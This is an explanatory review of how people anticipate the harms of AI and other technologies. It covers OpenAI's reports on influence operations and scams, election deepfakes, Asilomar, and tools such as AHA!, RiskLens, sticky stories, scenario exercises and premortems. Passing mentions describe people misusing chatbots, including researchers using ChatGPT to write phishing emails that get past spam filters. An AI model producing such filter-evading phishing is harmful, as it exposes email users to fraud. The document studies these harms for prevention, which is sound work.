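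In 2022 it was too early to count influence operations as a false alarm and medical spam as a miss when scoring OpenAI's predictions. For a long time, people had to join a waiting list to use GPT-3, so a propaganda agency would have had to apply for access and then hide what it was doing. OpenAI's precautions may have kept such agencies away. OpenAI may also have failed to notice any that got in, since skilled propagandists try harder than medical spammers to look like ordinary customers.

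### Whether the original fear came true

A warning that hasn't come true may be wrong or early, or it may have led people to prevent the harm. If it was wrong, the harm should stay rare even where nobody took precautions. If it was early, the harm should appear once the technology improves or spreads. If the warning worked, the harm should still appear wherever people ignored it.

OpenAI's warning about influence operations later proved at least partly correct. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes ten cases of abuse, including covert influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran. The ten cases also include a scam and comment spam, kinds of misuse that had surprised the company. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025), another OpenAI report found that attackers mostly added AI to methods they already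 used.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked for help with reports on a campaign against critics of the government. The reports suggested that the campaign employed at least hundreds of people and used thousands of fake accounts. The user also asked ChatGPT to plan an operation against Japan's prime minister, but it refused. Later reports from the same user suggested that the operation went ahead without ChatGPT's help, so the refusal evidently didn't prevent the harm, and the user may just have gone elsewhere.

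Propagandists clearly use language models, but it is much less clear that the models have made propaganda more successful. OpenAI rates influence operations on a scale from 1 to 6 according to how far their material spreads. It put two of the operations in its February 2026 report at the low end of category 4, meaning they reached mainstream media. One defended an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina, but typical posts on its Facebook pages drew fewer than ten reactions. The other criticised the United States and its allies in Africa, and did similarly poorly on social media.

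Both operations got their rating because news websites published their articles. Some of the African articles appeared under the name of "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a Norwegian-trained academic, but OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists. Articles did better than short comments in these two cases, so the company's original worry about longer text looks more sensible than it did in 2022, though two cases can't settle the matter. A third operation, linked to Russia, produced social media posts in batches. Some posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. If that is right, propagandists are held back more by a shortage of readers than by a shortage of text, so cheaper text doesn't solve their main problem.

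Later cases had even less effect. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that posted about American tariffs and about data centres raising electricity prices. Most of the posts it identified drew little or no response, and the report put the activity in the lowest category. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a group of accounts promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

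OpenAI made all of these assessments itself, and it benefits both if the misuse of its products seems to have little effect and if the public associates opposition to data centres with foreign agents. It can also assess only the operations it detects. The Chinese campaign against critics used other AI models on its own computers, where OpenAI couldn't monitor them. OpenAI's scale measures how widely a message spreads, not whether anyone believes it.

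If the warning was that propagandists would use language models, it was correct and a few years early. If it was that language models would make propaganda noticeably more persuasive or far-reaching, these cases neither support nor refute it. Scams that use language models have become a serious business. One operation in Cambodia used ChatGPT and an automated chatbot to pose as a dating agency for Indonesian men, and OpenAI thought it was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month.

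### Election deepfakes in 2024

Before the many national elections of 2024, politicians, researchers and journalists warned that deepfakes would deceive voters. In January, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Rao and colleagues mention a deepfake video of an American congressman promising military support for Taiwan's governing party before an election. But no deepfake is known to have changed the result of a major election that year.

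The warnings may have helped prevent harm. American regulators declared robocalls with AI-generated voices illegal within weeks of the New Hampshire calls, and large technology companies promised to detect and label deceptive election material. Journalists and voters were also expecting fakes, which may have made them harder to fool. But anyone could still download programs for making deepfakes and use them illegally. A comparison between countries could test whether precautions were the main reason for the lack of damage. If they were, deepfakes should have done much more harm in countries that took few precautions.

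The warnings may instead have been wrong about how elections work. People who wanted to mislead voters could already take a real photograph out of context or invent a quotation, and a deepfake needs an audience like any other lie. OpenAI found that the popularity of an account matters more than the use of AI, which fits this explanation. Many voters have also already made up their minds, and a fake that confirms their views doesn't change their vote.

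The warnings may instead have been early. Deepfakes are getting cheaper and more convincing, and one year with little recorded harm is weak evidence about later elections. Some harm may also have gone unrecorded. If a fake recording swayed one voter in a thousand, the official result would look the same as if the candidate had campaigned slightly worse, so the recording could decide a close election without anyone being able to prove it.

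Whichever explanation is right, deepfakes did much harm outside politics. The AI Incident Database contains dozens of cases of fake intimate images, overwhelmingly of women and girls. According to Hoffmann, image generators had existed since about 2017, but incidents surged once apps for making such pictures became widely available online. The election warnings were partly right, because people did use the technology to deceive and hurt others. But public attention concentrated on voters, while schoolgirls and company accountants needed protection at least as much.

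### The Asilomar meeting

The best-known case of scientists acting on a warning about their own research came half a century earlier. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some of them worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people, because the species they used lives in the human gut. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do.

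They agreed that most of the research could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed that some experiments should not be done yet. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years. The technique became routine in laboratories and factories around the world, and no epidemic is known to have begun with this kind of experiment.

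Judged only by recorded harms, the warning was a false alarm, and its critics have often described it that way. Its defenders can reply that the precautions worked. That reply is weakened somewhat because accidents did not become more common as governments loosened the rules and many more laboratories took up the work, as they should have if strict rules had been all that prevented disaster. Researchers also tested one of the original fears directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, and found that the bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. However, some protection remained because laboratories kept using weakened bacteria long after the rules allowed them more freedom.

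The specific fear was therefore probably exaggerated, but acting on it was not necessarily a mistake. In 1975 nobody had done the experiments that later gave reassurance, and the possible harm included an epidemic. The precautions delayed some research by months or years, and regulators could withdraw them as evidence came in. A false alarm of this kind does much less harm than a missed danger. The precautions would have done more harm if they had been hard to change, or if scientists had stopped doing the experiments that could show whether they were needed.

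The participants at Asilomar discussed accidents, but the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. During the same decade, the Soviet Union started a secret programme that used genetic engineering to make disease agents more suitable as weapons, for example by making them resistant to antibiotics. The organisers had thought about weapons and decided not to discuss them, so the omission was not quite a failure to foresee the harm. They had limited time, and a meeting of biologists could do little about a secret military programme in another country. Still, scientists who remember Asilomar as the time their profession worried too much are overlooking the danger of weapons.

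## Prompts, crowds and language models as aids

Most researchers who wonder what harm their work could do have no arms-control specialist to question them and no conference of 140 colleagues to consult. Deng and colleagues designed an assessment template that gives these researchers questions to answer. Several newer tools also suggest answers, drawn from strangers on the internet, language models or records of past accidents.

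### A grid of people and errors

Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, describe one of the most systematic of these tools. Its name stands for "Anticipating Harms of AI", and developers are supposed to use it before they build or release a system. This is how it might work for the translation software that turned a greeting into a threat:

1. Describe the deployment. A social network translates public posts automatically, and the police act on the translations. The description has to state what people do with the output. When it didn't, in early trials, people tended to write about ways to misuse the system instead of the consequences of its errors.
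2. List the people affected. A language model suggests them and the user edits the list. Suppose it contains the author of a post, the author's family, a reader, a police officer, the social network and other speakers of the author's language.
3. List ways the system can misbehave. It might turn a harmless post into a threat, turn a threat into something harmless, drop the word "not", repeat the same mistake for months, or translate one dialect much worse than another.
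4. Write a short story for each combination. Six kinds of people and five kinds of misbehaviour make 30 stories. Each one addresses the reader as the person affected and stops before the consequence: "You are the author of a post. The software translates your greeting as a threat. You may be harmed because..."
5. Get endings. Three crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) and three runs of a language model complete each story, which makes 180 endings.

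The grid, called an ethical matrix, comes from debates about biotechnology in food production. It is useful because it includes combinations few people would consider unprompted. A researcher may think of the arrested author, for example, but not of the officer who has to answer for a wrongful arrest. Boyarskaya and colleagues had recommended working through the people and circumstances in much the same way but hadn't tested whether it helped. One of them, Alexandra Olteanu, also worked on AHA!, which was tested.

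### What the grid produced

Buçinca and colleagues applied the method to five imaginary systems that make yes-or-no decisions. The systems screened job applicants, assessed loans, removed toxic posts, reported toxic emails to an employee's manager and diagnosed disease. They used 98 crowd workers and GPT-3 to collect 4,113 endings, read them all and judged only 7% to be meaningless. The standard was low, because an ending only had to make sense, describe a harm and fit the system, even if the harm was unlikely or minor.

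People wrote more about insults to particular groups when the software missed toxic language, and more about lost jobs and opportunities when it wrongly accused someone. A developer who considers only false accusations will therefore tend to overlook some of the harms. Specifying that an error was severe or repeated made no significant difference, perhaps because the wording changed only slightly ("posts contain" instead of "a post contains").

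Crowd workers and GPT-3 produced a similar variety of harms, and their combined lists had more variety than either list alone. For the hiring system, each source produced about 11 kinds of harm per affected group, and together they produced 13.6. But the combined lists were also about twice as long, so a longer list from either source would probably have achieved some of this gain. The sources did differ in content. Crowd workers listed more harms involving legal trouble and damaged reputations, while GPT-3 listed more involving well-being and access to money or work.

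Nine specialists in responsible AI then tried to think of harms themselves before looking at the lists. All nine pointed out harms on the lists that seemed sensible and that they doubted they would have thought of. One had forgotten the stress on content moderators and said, "I should have thought about them". This is encouraging, but it rests on the specialists' own impressions of what they would have missed. Buçinca and colleagues didn't test whether anyone would design a system differently after reading the lists.

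AHA! also covers only harm from errors, so it would miss the harm from Starbucks' scheduling software, which worked as intended. It leaves out malicious use too, though this is common in recorded incidents. A user could add columns for malicious use, but Buçinca and colleagues didn't try this.

*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) uses a similar grid but starts with the faults that make a system go wrong. Examples include training data that underrepresents some groups and a hospital letting software make decisions when its makers meant it only to assist. *ECHO* puts each fault into a short story about diagnosis or hiring, and people and a language model judge which harms might follow. Their answers varied with the fault and the setting. Connecting a harm to its cause could help developers decide what to fix, but these judgements of plausibility don't show that the faults actually lead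 to those harms.

### Starting from past cases

Other tools draw on harms that have already happened. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, describe two of them, BLIP and Farsight, before presenting their own. BLIP collects undesirable consequences of digital technology from online articles, then summarises and sorts them so that researchers can look for ones relevant to their projects. Farsight is for people who write prompts to build AI applications. It displays reports of incidents that resemble the prompt, and it suggests possible uses, affected people and harms that the user can edit. People who might never have looked for such reports therefore see them while the application is still easy to change.

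However, a tool that matches text can easily pick an irrelevant case. RiskLens is designed to avoid this by classifying products and 2,034 past incidents by eight features, such as the type of AI, the field of use and the intended users. An incident's score rises with each feature it shares with the product, but some features count more than others. A shared type of AI, for example, counts more than twice as much as a shared way of interacting with users. Similar wording also raises the score. The user sees the five highest-scoring incidents, along with imagined scenarios, suggested precautions, and ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency.

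To test the ranking, Tang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o compare the cases RiskLens chose for 50 products with cases chosen only for similar wording. GPT-4o preferred RiskLens's cases in 212 of 246 comparisons (86%). For an email marketing tool, RiskLens chose a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write phishing emails that could get past spam filters, while the other method chose one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous challenge to a user.

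GPT-4o had also produced the relevance ratings that Tang and colleagues used to train RiskLens, so the test partly measures GPT-4o's agreement with itself. One of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 43, which makes the result more credible, though someone outside the project would have been a better judge.

In a second test, Tang and colleagues trained the ranking on data up to October 2024 and applied it to 150 products from the next 20 months. GPT-4o selected the ranking's choices 85% of the time, but it judged only whether an incident seemed relevant to a newer product. Nobody checked whether the products went on to cause similar harm, so the test does not show that the ranking can foresee harm.

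Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people with AI experience to draw up a plan for assessing a product's risks, use RiskLens, and then revise the plan. Participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and clarity. The study had no comparison group or outside raters, so the plans may have improved simply because participants worked on them twice.

The participants' reasons for rejecting incidents were more informative. One pointed out that a case about missing consent might not apply to a company that already had its users' consent. Tang and colleagues argue that someone who rejects a case for a good reason has still learned something about the product, and this seems right. With a past incident, a researcher can investigate which circumstances allowed the failure and whether her own system shares them.

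### Which harms language models leave out

Instead of using these tools, a researcher could ask a chatbot what might go wrong. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024) tested what harms language models would name in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*. They collected 17,590 news articles from 2020 to mid-2023 that mentioned harm from AI, and used a language model to separate each article's description of the technology from the harms it reported. They then trained two models on most of this material. These two models and two general-purpose models each wrote one harm for each of 514 descriptions not used in the training.

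| Kind of harm | News articles | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | GPT-3 trained on news | Mistral-7B trained on news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Societal, such as disinformation and bias | 42% | 27% | 25% | 36% | 42% |
| Privacy | 17% | 24% | 17% | 13% | 10% |
| Economic, such as job losses | 10% | 25% | 33% | 9% | 14% |
| Poor regulation or accountability | 7% | 0.8% | 0% | 9% | 6% |
| Difficulty recognising AI-made content | 1.9% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
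| Unsafe vehicles and drones | 1.2% | 0% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

(Four other categories make up the rest.)

The two general-purpose models each missed two categories entirely, while the models trained on news covered all ten. The zeros in the last two rows are a minor concern, because those categories account for only about 16 of the 514 harms from the news and each model had one attempt per description. GPT-4 might well have covered them if it had written ten harms for each description. The difference in proportions is harder to explain this way. GPT-4 wrote about economic harm two and a half times as often as the newspapers did, and hardly ever about who is accountable when a system fails.

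Newspapers aren't a neutral standard either. Allaham and Diakopoulos note that the news articles they used lacked two harms that appear in academic work, alienation and loss of agency. They also split the articles at random, so the training and test sets came from the same years. The models trained on news had learned what journalists were writing about, which is different from predicting what would happen next. Training on earlier articles and testing on later ones would have come closer to testing foresight. All four models are now old, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones.

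Most of the harms the models suggested were also plausible but short on detail. Allaham and Diakopoulos rated no harm from any model implausible and more than 90% of each model's harms very plausible, but they considered only 13% to 38% detailed enough. GPT-3 wrote, for example, that using AI to manipulate voters "can lead to a loss of trust in politics and democracy". This is plausible partly because it is too vague to be wrong. And if nearly every suggestion is very plausible, plausibility can't help a researcher choose which ones to investigate.

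### Stories for engineers who aren't interested

All these tools are designed for users who want to find harms. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied people without that motivation in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI means "responsible AI"). They spent about 22 hours observing a technology organisation where data scientists mostly ignored the templates, training and personal coaching offered by the governance team. When asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

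Nahar and colleagues suspected that such engineers had heard so much about racial and gender bias that they thought it was the whole subject. They therefore built a tool that generates "sticky stories", meant to be surprising, concrete, severe and relevant to the engineer's own project. In one, software schedules lift repairs in an office building according to how much people use each lift. Only one employee needs the accessible lift, so the software keeps postponing its repairs until the lift breaks down and traps him for hours.

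The tool starts with a grid of harms and people, including people whom the engineer would probably overlook. A language model writes a story for each combination and then writes new versions that avoid the obvious ideas in the first ones. The tool groups similar stories and picks from the smallest groups, which contain the unusual ones. It then rewrites the chosen stories to make them more detailed and severe, and shows the engineer the two most severe.

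Nahar and colleagues tested the stories on 29 practitioners, mostly people who weren't advocates of responsible AI. Each looked for harms in a project of their own, first without stories and then, for a different type of harm, with either sticky stories or ordinary ones from a simple prompt. These were the average results:

| | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes spent, without and then with stories | 7.5, then 8.3 | 5.4, then 16.6 |
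| Harms listed, without and then with stories | 1.5, then 1.3 | 1.3, then 2.3 |
| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The task without stories always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the second task. But both groups did the tasks in that order, so it doesn't explain why sticky stories worked so much better than ordinary examples, which barely changed what people did. For an engineer who sees no reason to look for harms, how memorable the examples are may matter more than how many there are.

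The stories could also distort her judgement. The tool selects them for surprise and severity, so they are probably less typical than the harms her system is likely to cause. A language model that Nahar and colleagues used as a judge rated 89% of sticky stories relevant to the system, compared with 98% of ordinary ones. Nahar and colleagues also cite research showing that emotional weight affects how people judge risk. An engineer who has just read about a man trapped in a lift may look harder for harms but overestimate how likely the dramatic ones are. She would do better to use the stories only to start her search and to estimate likelihood from other evidence.

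### AI in a brainstorm

Teams often assess risks together, and an AI assistant could help or interrupt them. For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops in which 54 people listed the benefits and risks of an AI system and possible precautions. Some teams considered a companion chatbot and others considered software for allocating donated kidneys. Half the teams had an AI assistant. An earlier version, used in preparatory workshops, had volunteered ideas. Participants found this intrusive, and one called it "patronising". The final version waited to be asked before giving hints, sorting the team's notes or looking up real incidents.

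For the chatbot, teams with the assistant listed 96 risks and teams without it listed 80. Paid raters considered the assisted teams' risks slightly more plausible (3.9 against 3.6 out of 5) and more severe, but no more novel. For the kidney software, teams listed 46 risks with the assistant and 42 without it, and the only significant difference was that the assisted teams' risks were more specific to that system. The assistant seems to have been most useful on a subject participants already understood. But only three teams with the assistant and three without it discussed the chatbot, and two of each discussed the kidney software, so one unusually productive team could explain much of the difference.

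Fewer than a quarter of the assisted teams' ideas came directly from the AI. The risks it suggested were mostly about what the model could do, while people wrote more about society and the long term. Govers and colleagues recommend that an assistant offer only hints at the start and do more later when a team is stuck or needs to organise its ideas. They also saw a danger at the end of a session, because one participant said the team became "less critical of what the tool said" when time was short.

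After the workshops, people who had used the assistant to assess the chatbot were less anxious about being responsible for such a system and more willing to recommend it, even though their teams had listed more risks. Govers and colleagues count this as an improvement. It may be one if participants felt better because they had found good precautions. But a long list might also have made them believe they had thought of everything, and the study provides no way to distinguish these explanations.

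### Citing people who have studied the harm

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, suggests that authors cite critical literature about their kind of technology instead of speculating on their own. A computer vision researcher, for instance, could cite scholars who study surveillance.

This has practical advantages over a generated list. Authors already have to read and cite related work, and a reviewer can check a citation more easily than a guess. A good study of a past harm also explains how the harm came about, which a one-sentence suggestion from a language model rarely does. That explanation helps the author with the later steps of working out how her result might be used and judging how likely harm is.

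However, the method depends on the quality of the literature, which neglects some kinds of harm, as Boyarskaya and colleagues warned. Urbina's field apparently had nothing on misuse to cite. Authors could also add the same few references to every paper without reading them. Citations would probably help most in fields like facial recognition, where critics have written a great deal that many authors haven't read.

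### What a longer list costs

Most of these tools make lists of possible harms longer, which tends to raise recall and lower precision. AHA! produced an average of more than 800 story endings per system, which would take almost seven hours to read at 30 seconds each. One of the specialists whom Buçinca and colleagues interviewed feared that sorting through the suggestions would become the real work. Another thought the length could be useful, because an executive might provide more money after hearing that there were 700 legal problems. That might work, but the number of suggestions mostly depends on how many stories someone paid for, so it is a poor measure of danger.

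Suppose that a new system will cause 8 harms. Working alone, its developer lists 10 possible harms, of which 3 will happen, so her precision is 30% and her recall is 37.5%. A tool then gives her 180 different suggestions that include 6 of the 8. If she accepts them all, her recall doubles to 75%, but her precision falls to about 3%. If she instead reviews them and keeps 4 of the 6 real harms and 17 of the 174 false alarms, her list of 21 has a recall of 50% and a precision of 19%, and is probably usable.

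These numbers are invented, but they show that the value of a long list depends on how well somebody sorts it. None of these studies measured how well people do this sorting. Buçinca and colleagues were reluctant to automate it because deciding which harms matter most involves values, and one of their specialists wanted to know whose values a severity score would reflect. But RiskLens automatically rates likelihood and harmfulness, and users can change the ratings. Participants found the ratings fairly useful, but Tang and colleagues didn't test their accuracy.

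Many harms recur, so a tool that reliably reminded developers of past reports would prevent some harm even if it never identified a new kind. A developer who had read about the first few cases of fake intimate images could have anticipated later ones, and a reminder about email spam might have helped OpenAI prepare for people who used GPT-3 for medical spam.

The objection is stronger when the technology changes. Tang and colleagues classified 1% of the products in their first collection as autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves), compared with 18% in the later collection. Records of incidents from the earlier period can't contain much about such agents because they hardly existed then. A catalogue of past AI accidents would probably have been useless to the drug designers. Language models have a similar weakness because they learned from what people had already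 written, although they can combine familiar elements in new ways, as in the story about the lift.

None of the studies of AHA!, ECHO, RiskLens, sticky stories, brainstorming and models trained on news compared the harms listed with what happened afterwards. They measured how many harms were listed, how varied they were, or how good they seemed to a reader. Only Nahar and colleagues followed up, asking people in a survey two months later whether they had changed anything in their projects. A change in a project's design wouldn't prove that the harm had been real.

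A researcher could now do part of the missing test by comparing the endings that crowd workers wrote for AHA! in the summer of 2022 with later incidents involving hiring software or automated diagnosis. She would have to decide what counts as a match before looking at the incidents, because vague endings can seem accurate in hindsight. She couldn't run the same test on a current language model by prompting it to answer as if it were 2022, because its training data probably includes reports of many of the incidents.

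## Scenarios and anticipatory governance

Other methods also use stories about the future, as AHA! does, but their users don't expect any particular story to come true. They write several of these stories, called scenarios, each set in a different possible future, to think through the consequences and work out what they would do in each.

### How a scenario exercise works

The method dates back to military planning in the 1950s, according to Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*. They repeat a common distinction between three kinds of scenario. People write predictive scenarios to work out what will happen, explorative ones to work out what could happen, and normative ones to work out how to reach a goal. Most exercises about the harms of new technology are explorative. Here is how one might run for the method of cloning a voice from ten seconds of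 speech:

1. Choose the technology and a date. The team picks voice cloning five years from now, which is far enough away for habits and laws to change but near enough for people to picture.
2. Vary the main uncertainties. The team doesn't know whether anyone will be able to download good cloning software, or whether banks will still accept a voice as proof of identity. Two answers to each question make four futures.
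3. Write each story from the position of somebody affected, such as a bank customer or a patient who has lost her own voice.
4. Extract harms and responses. The team lists what went wrong in each story, who could have prevented it, and which precautions would have helped in more than one future.

The four stories might contain these harms:

| | Banks still accept voices | Banks no longer accept voices |
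| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone can download cloning software | Criminals empty accounts by phone | A patient who speaks through a clone of her old voice can't persuade her bank that she is real |
| Companies offer cloning only to customers they have checked | Fraud is rarer, but a few companies hold recordings of millions of voices | Customers without a smartphone can't pass the new identity checks |

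A team that imagined only one future, in which cloning improves and fraud rises, would probably overlook the patient, whose problem comes from the defence against fraud. The team can also look for precautions that work across different futures. An identity check that needs neither a voice nor a smartphone would help in at least three of the four.

The team's choice of uncertainties limits which futures it can find, and two uncertainties are few. But six uncertainties with three possible answers each make 729 futures, too many to write up. Energy and climate researchers often use Cross-Impact Balance to reduce the number. Experts judge how strongly each development would encourage or hinder each of the others, and a program keeps only the internally consistent combinations. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) points out that the experts are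 usually a small, hand-picked group, so their agreed ratings may reflect the majority's view or group dynamics.

The Futures Wheel is a simpler exercise in which a team writes a change in the middle of a sheet of paper, puts its direct consequences in a ring around it, and then adds the consequences of those consequences. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) describes a test with young, frequent chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds. Teams that started from risks generated by a network of simulated agents found more second- and third-order risks than teams that started from risks written by practitioners. They followed the chain of consequences further, but a third-order risk requires three things to happen in turn, so these are also the risks least likely to occur.

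Scenarios have become popular in computer science. Barnett and colleagues found 59 papers from the past decade that used them to explore the future of a technology. About two appeared each year until 2020, and 15 appeared in 2024. Only ten of the 59 were mainly about anticipating threats and risks. The most common aim, in 22 papers, was to learn what users and other affected people wanted.

The written results of such exercises may be incomplete. In one of the reviewed papers, participants used model cards to reflect on the ethics of what they were building, but wrote down only the development decisions they considered ethical.

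### What lay writers added

Experts write most lists of AI's possible harms. To see what other people would add, *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) asked residents of the European Union to read a short introduction to generative AI, then write a story of about 300 words on how it could harm the news five years in the future. The researchers blocked pasting into the form to keep participants from using chatbots to write the stories.

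Kieslich and colleagues collected 156 stories. They discarded 20 that were off topic and 17 that showed at least two signs of haste or of AI authorship. Of the remaining 119 writers, 35 took part as ordinary news consumers, 41 had worked in journalism, marketing or creative writing, and 43 worked in information technology.

Nearly every story described worse journalism, and all three groups often wrote about job losses, fake news and a more divided society. News consumers wrote most about mental harm and about no longer knowing what to trust. Technology workers were more likely than the others to mention hacking, and professional writers gave the most varied account of how journalism might decline.

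Earlier expert lists focused on harm to consumers and society. The stories also covered the pressures on people who work in the news and the compromises these lead to. In one, a journalist called Alejandro has to decide whether to use a tool he knows may be unreliable or spend longer doing his own research. Many of the characters who cause harm mean well but fail to foresee the result.

None of the 119 lay writers mentioned AI's environmental harms, which several expert lists include. Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions directed attention to the news, and they regard lay stories as a supplement to expert assessment, not a replacement. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) likewise argues that lay people know their own situations and can identify what experts miss.

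The differences between the groups are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers told each group to choose a main character from its own group. A programmer who has to write about a programmer will naturally mention hacking. The harms that all three groups named were already prominent in newspapers in 2023. The most useful contributions were probably the specific ones, like Alejandro's dilemma, which describe how a harm happens and who could have acted differently.

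After finishing their stories, participants considered whether a law requiring labels on AI-generated content would have changed the outcome. Between 34% and 44% of each group thought it would be highly effective. But 29% of the professional writers thought it would have no effect, compared with 18% of the technology workers and 15% of the news consumers. Some expected readers to get used to the labels, as smokers do with warnings on cigarette packets. Others pointed out that propagandists wouldn't use them.

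### Stories that language models write and rate

Collecting 119 usable stories takes time and money. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had GPT-4 write them instead, set in the United States in 2029. When they gave it only a broad theme, its stories were repetitive. Nine of its ten stories about well-being involved mental harm, and none involved physical harm. They then gave it the list of 50 specific harms that Kieslich and colleagues had drawn from the human stories, and it produced suitable stories for 39 of them. Much of the variety in GPT-4's stories therefore came from the lay writers. Discrimination was one of the harms GPT-4 failed to depict, perhaps because of its content filters.

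In the United States, 234 people rated the stories and on average gave them 3.94 out of 5 for plausibility. GPT-4 also rewrote each story as if the European Union's labelling rules were in force. When raters compared the versions, the average severity score fell from 3.66 for the originals to 3.28 for the rewritten stories. In one original, a reader called Mary can't escape a stream of partisan articles. In the rewritten version, labels prompt her to look for human authors who disagree, and she makes up her own mind. Raters scored this version two points lower for severity.

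The raters were responding to a story, written by GPT-4, in which Mary notices the labels and acts on them. Many of the professional writers in the earlier study doubted that labels would work this way. A fall in the ratings may therefore reflect the story's optimistic portrayal of the law more than the law's likely effect.

In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, the same group (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) also replaced most of the human raters. They started with GPT-4's stories about political manipulation, unemployment and sensational news, and with remedies suggested by lay people. The 31 remedies for political manipulation alone can be combined in more than two billion ways. A search program tried out combinations, a language model rewrote the stories to fit each one, and another model estimated how severe, widespread and plausible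 people would find the result.

The human ratings were hard to imitate because people agreed so little with one another. Their agreement on the original stories averaged 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Barnett and colleagues therefore collected new ratings from 109 people for 18 stories, or about 36 ratings per story. The model's scores correlated with these ratings at 0.79 for severity and 0.62 for plausibility. Averaging that many ratings largely cancels out individual differences, so a model can match the average reader even though readers disagree.

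When reducing harm was the only criterion, the program selected between 7 and 15 remedies at once. These included some that the researchers, acting as an expert panel, had judged unworkable, such as making it illegal to misrepresent the facts with AI. When harm, cost and public support had equal weight, the program selected one or two.

Barnett and colleagues state that they measured perceived, not actual, reductions in harm. No one compared the stories with real events. One model wrote a story about a harm, a model wrote what a remedy would do about it, and another estimated how bad a reader would think the harm was. The researchers recommend the method for deciding which policies to examine further, which seems to be the most it can support.

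### Why detailed stories seem likely

A story can be rated 3.94 out of 5 for plausibility and still be improbable. Each added detail makes a story less probable, because one more thing has to be true, but a well-chosen detail often makes the story more believable.

Adding a cause to a scenario can make it seem more probable, as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1982 with professional forecasters at a conference. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. An invasion is only one of the ways relations could break down, so the second scenario can't be more probable than the first. Yet the second group's average estimate was 0.47%, and the first group's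 was 0.14%. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

Breaking a possibility into parts has a similar effect. For a 1994 paper, Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen American death had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73%. A team that separately estimates the likelihood of eight vivid misuse scenarios will probably arrive at a higher total than if it had estimated misuse as a whole.

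Scenario exercises can lead experts to judge too many outcomes likely. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described exercises in which specialists worked through possible futures for countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have seceded. As they elaborated more scenarios, they found more of them likely, until their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The effect was strongest in open-minded experts who drew on many ideas, because they could see how almost anything might happen, although they otherwise made better forecasts.

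Some inflation of a harm's estimated probability may be acceptable if the team had previously ignored that harm, since it would otherwise treat the probability as zero. Inflation becomes a problem when the team uses its scenarios to decide which harm should get the most funding. A team can guard against this by estimating probabilities before writing the scenarios, checking that the estimates for competing futures add up to 100%, and including a future in which nothing much goes wrong.

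### Assuming the project has failed

The premortem is a shorter exercise that considers a single bad future. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in a 2007 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. Before a project starts, its leader asks the team to imagine that the project has failed disastrously. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until the leader has a complete list, and the team changes its plan accordingly. The leader of a voice-cloning project, for example, might ask the team to imagine that their paper has done serious damage five years from now and to explain how.

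The exercise might help with a problem that Deng and colleagues found in companies, where the researcher working on face-swapping kept quiet to avoid spoiling a manager's excitement. In a premortem, the manager has asked for bad news, and people look cleverer if they can think of some.

Klein supported the method with a single experiment, which Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. He wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. Many later descriptions of the premortem repeat the figure, but Klein's claim misrepresents the experiment. As *The premortem* explains, people who treated an event as certain produced about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen. The experimenters counted the reasons but didn't measure whether people predicted what would go wrong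 any better. Certainty also seems to have mattered more than imagining the event in the past, so a leader could perhaps get the same benefit by saying that the project will definitely fail.

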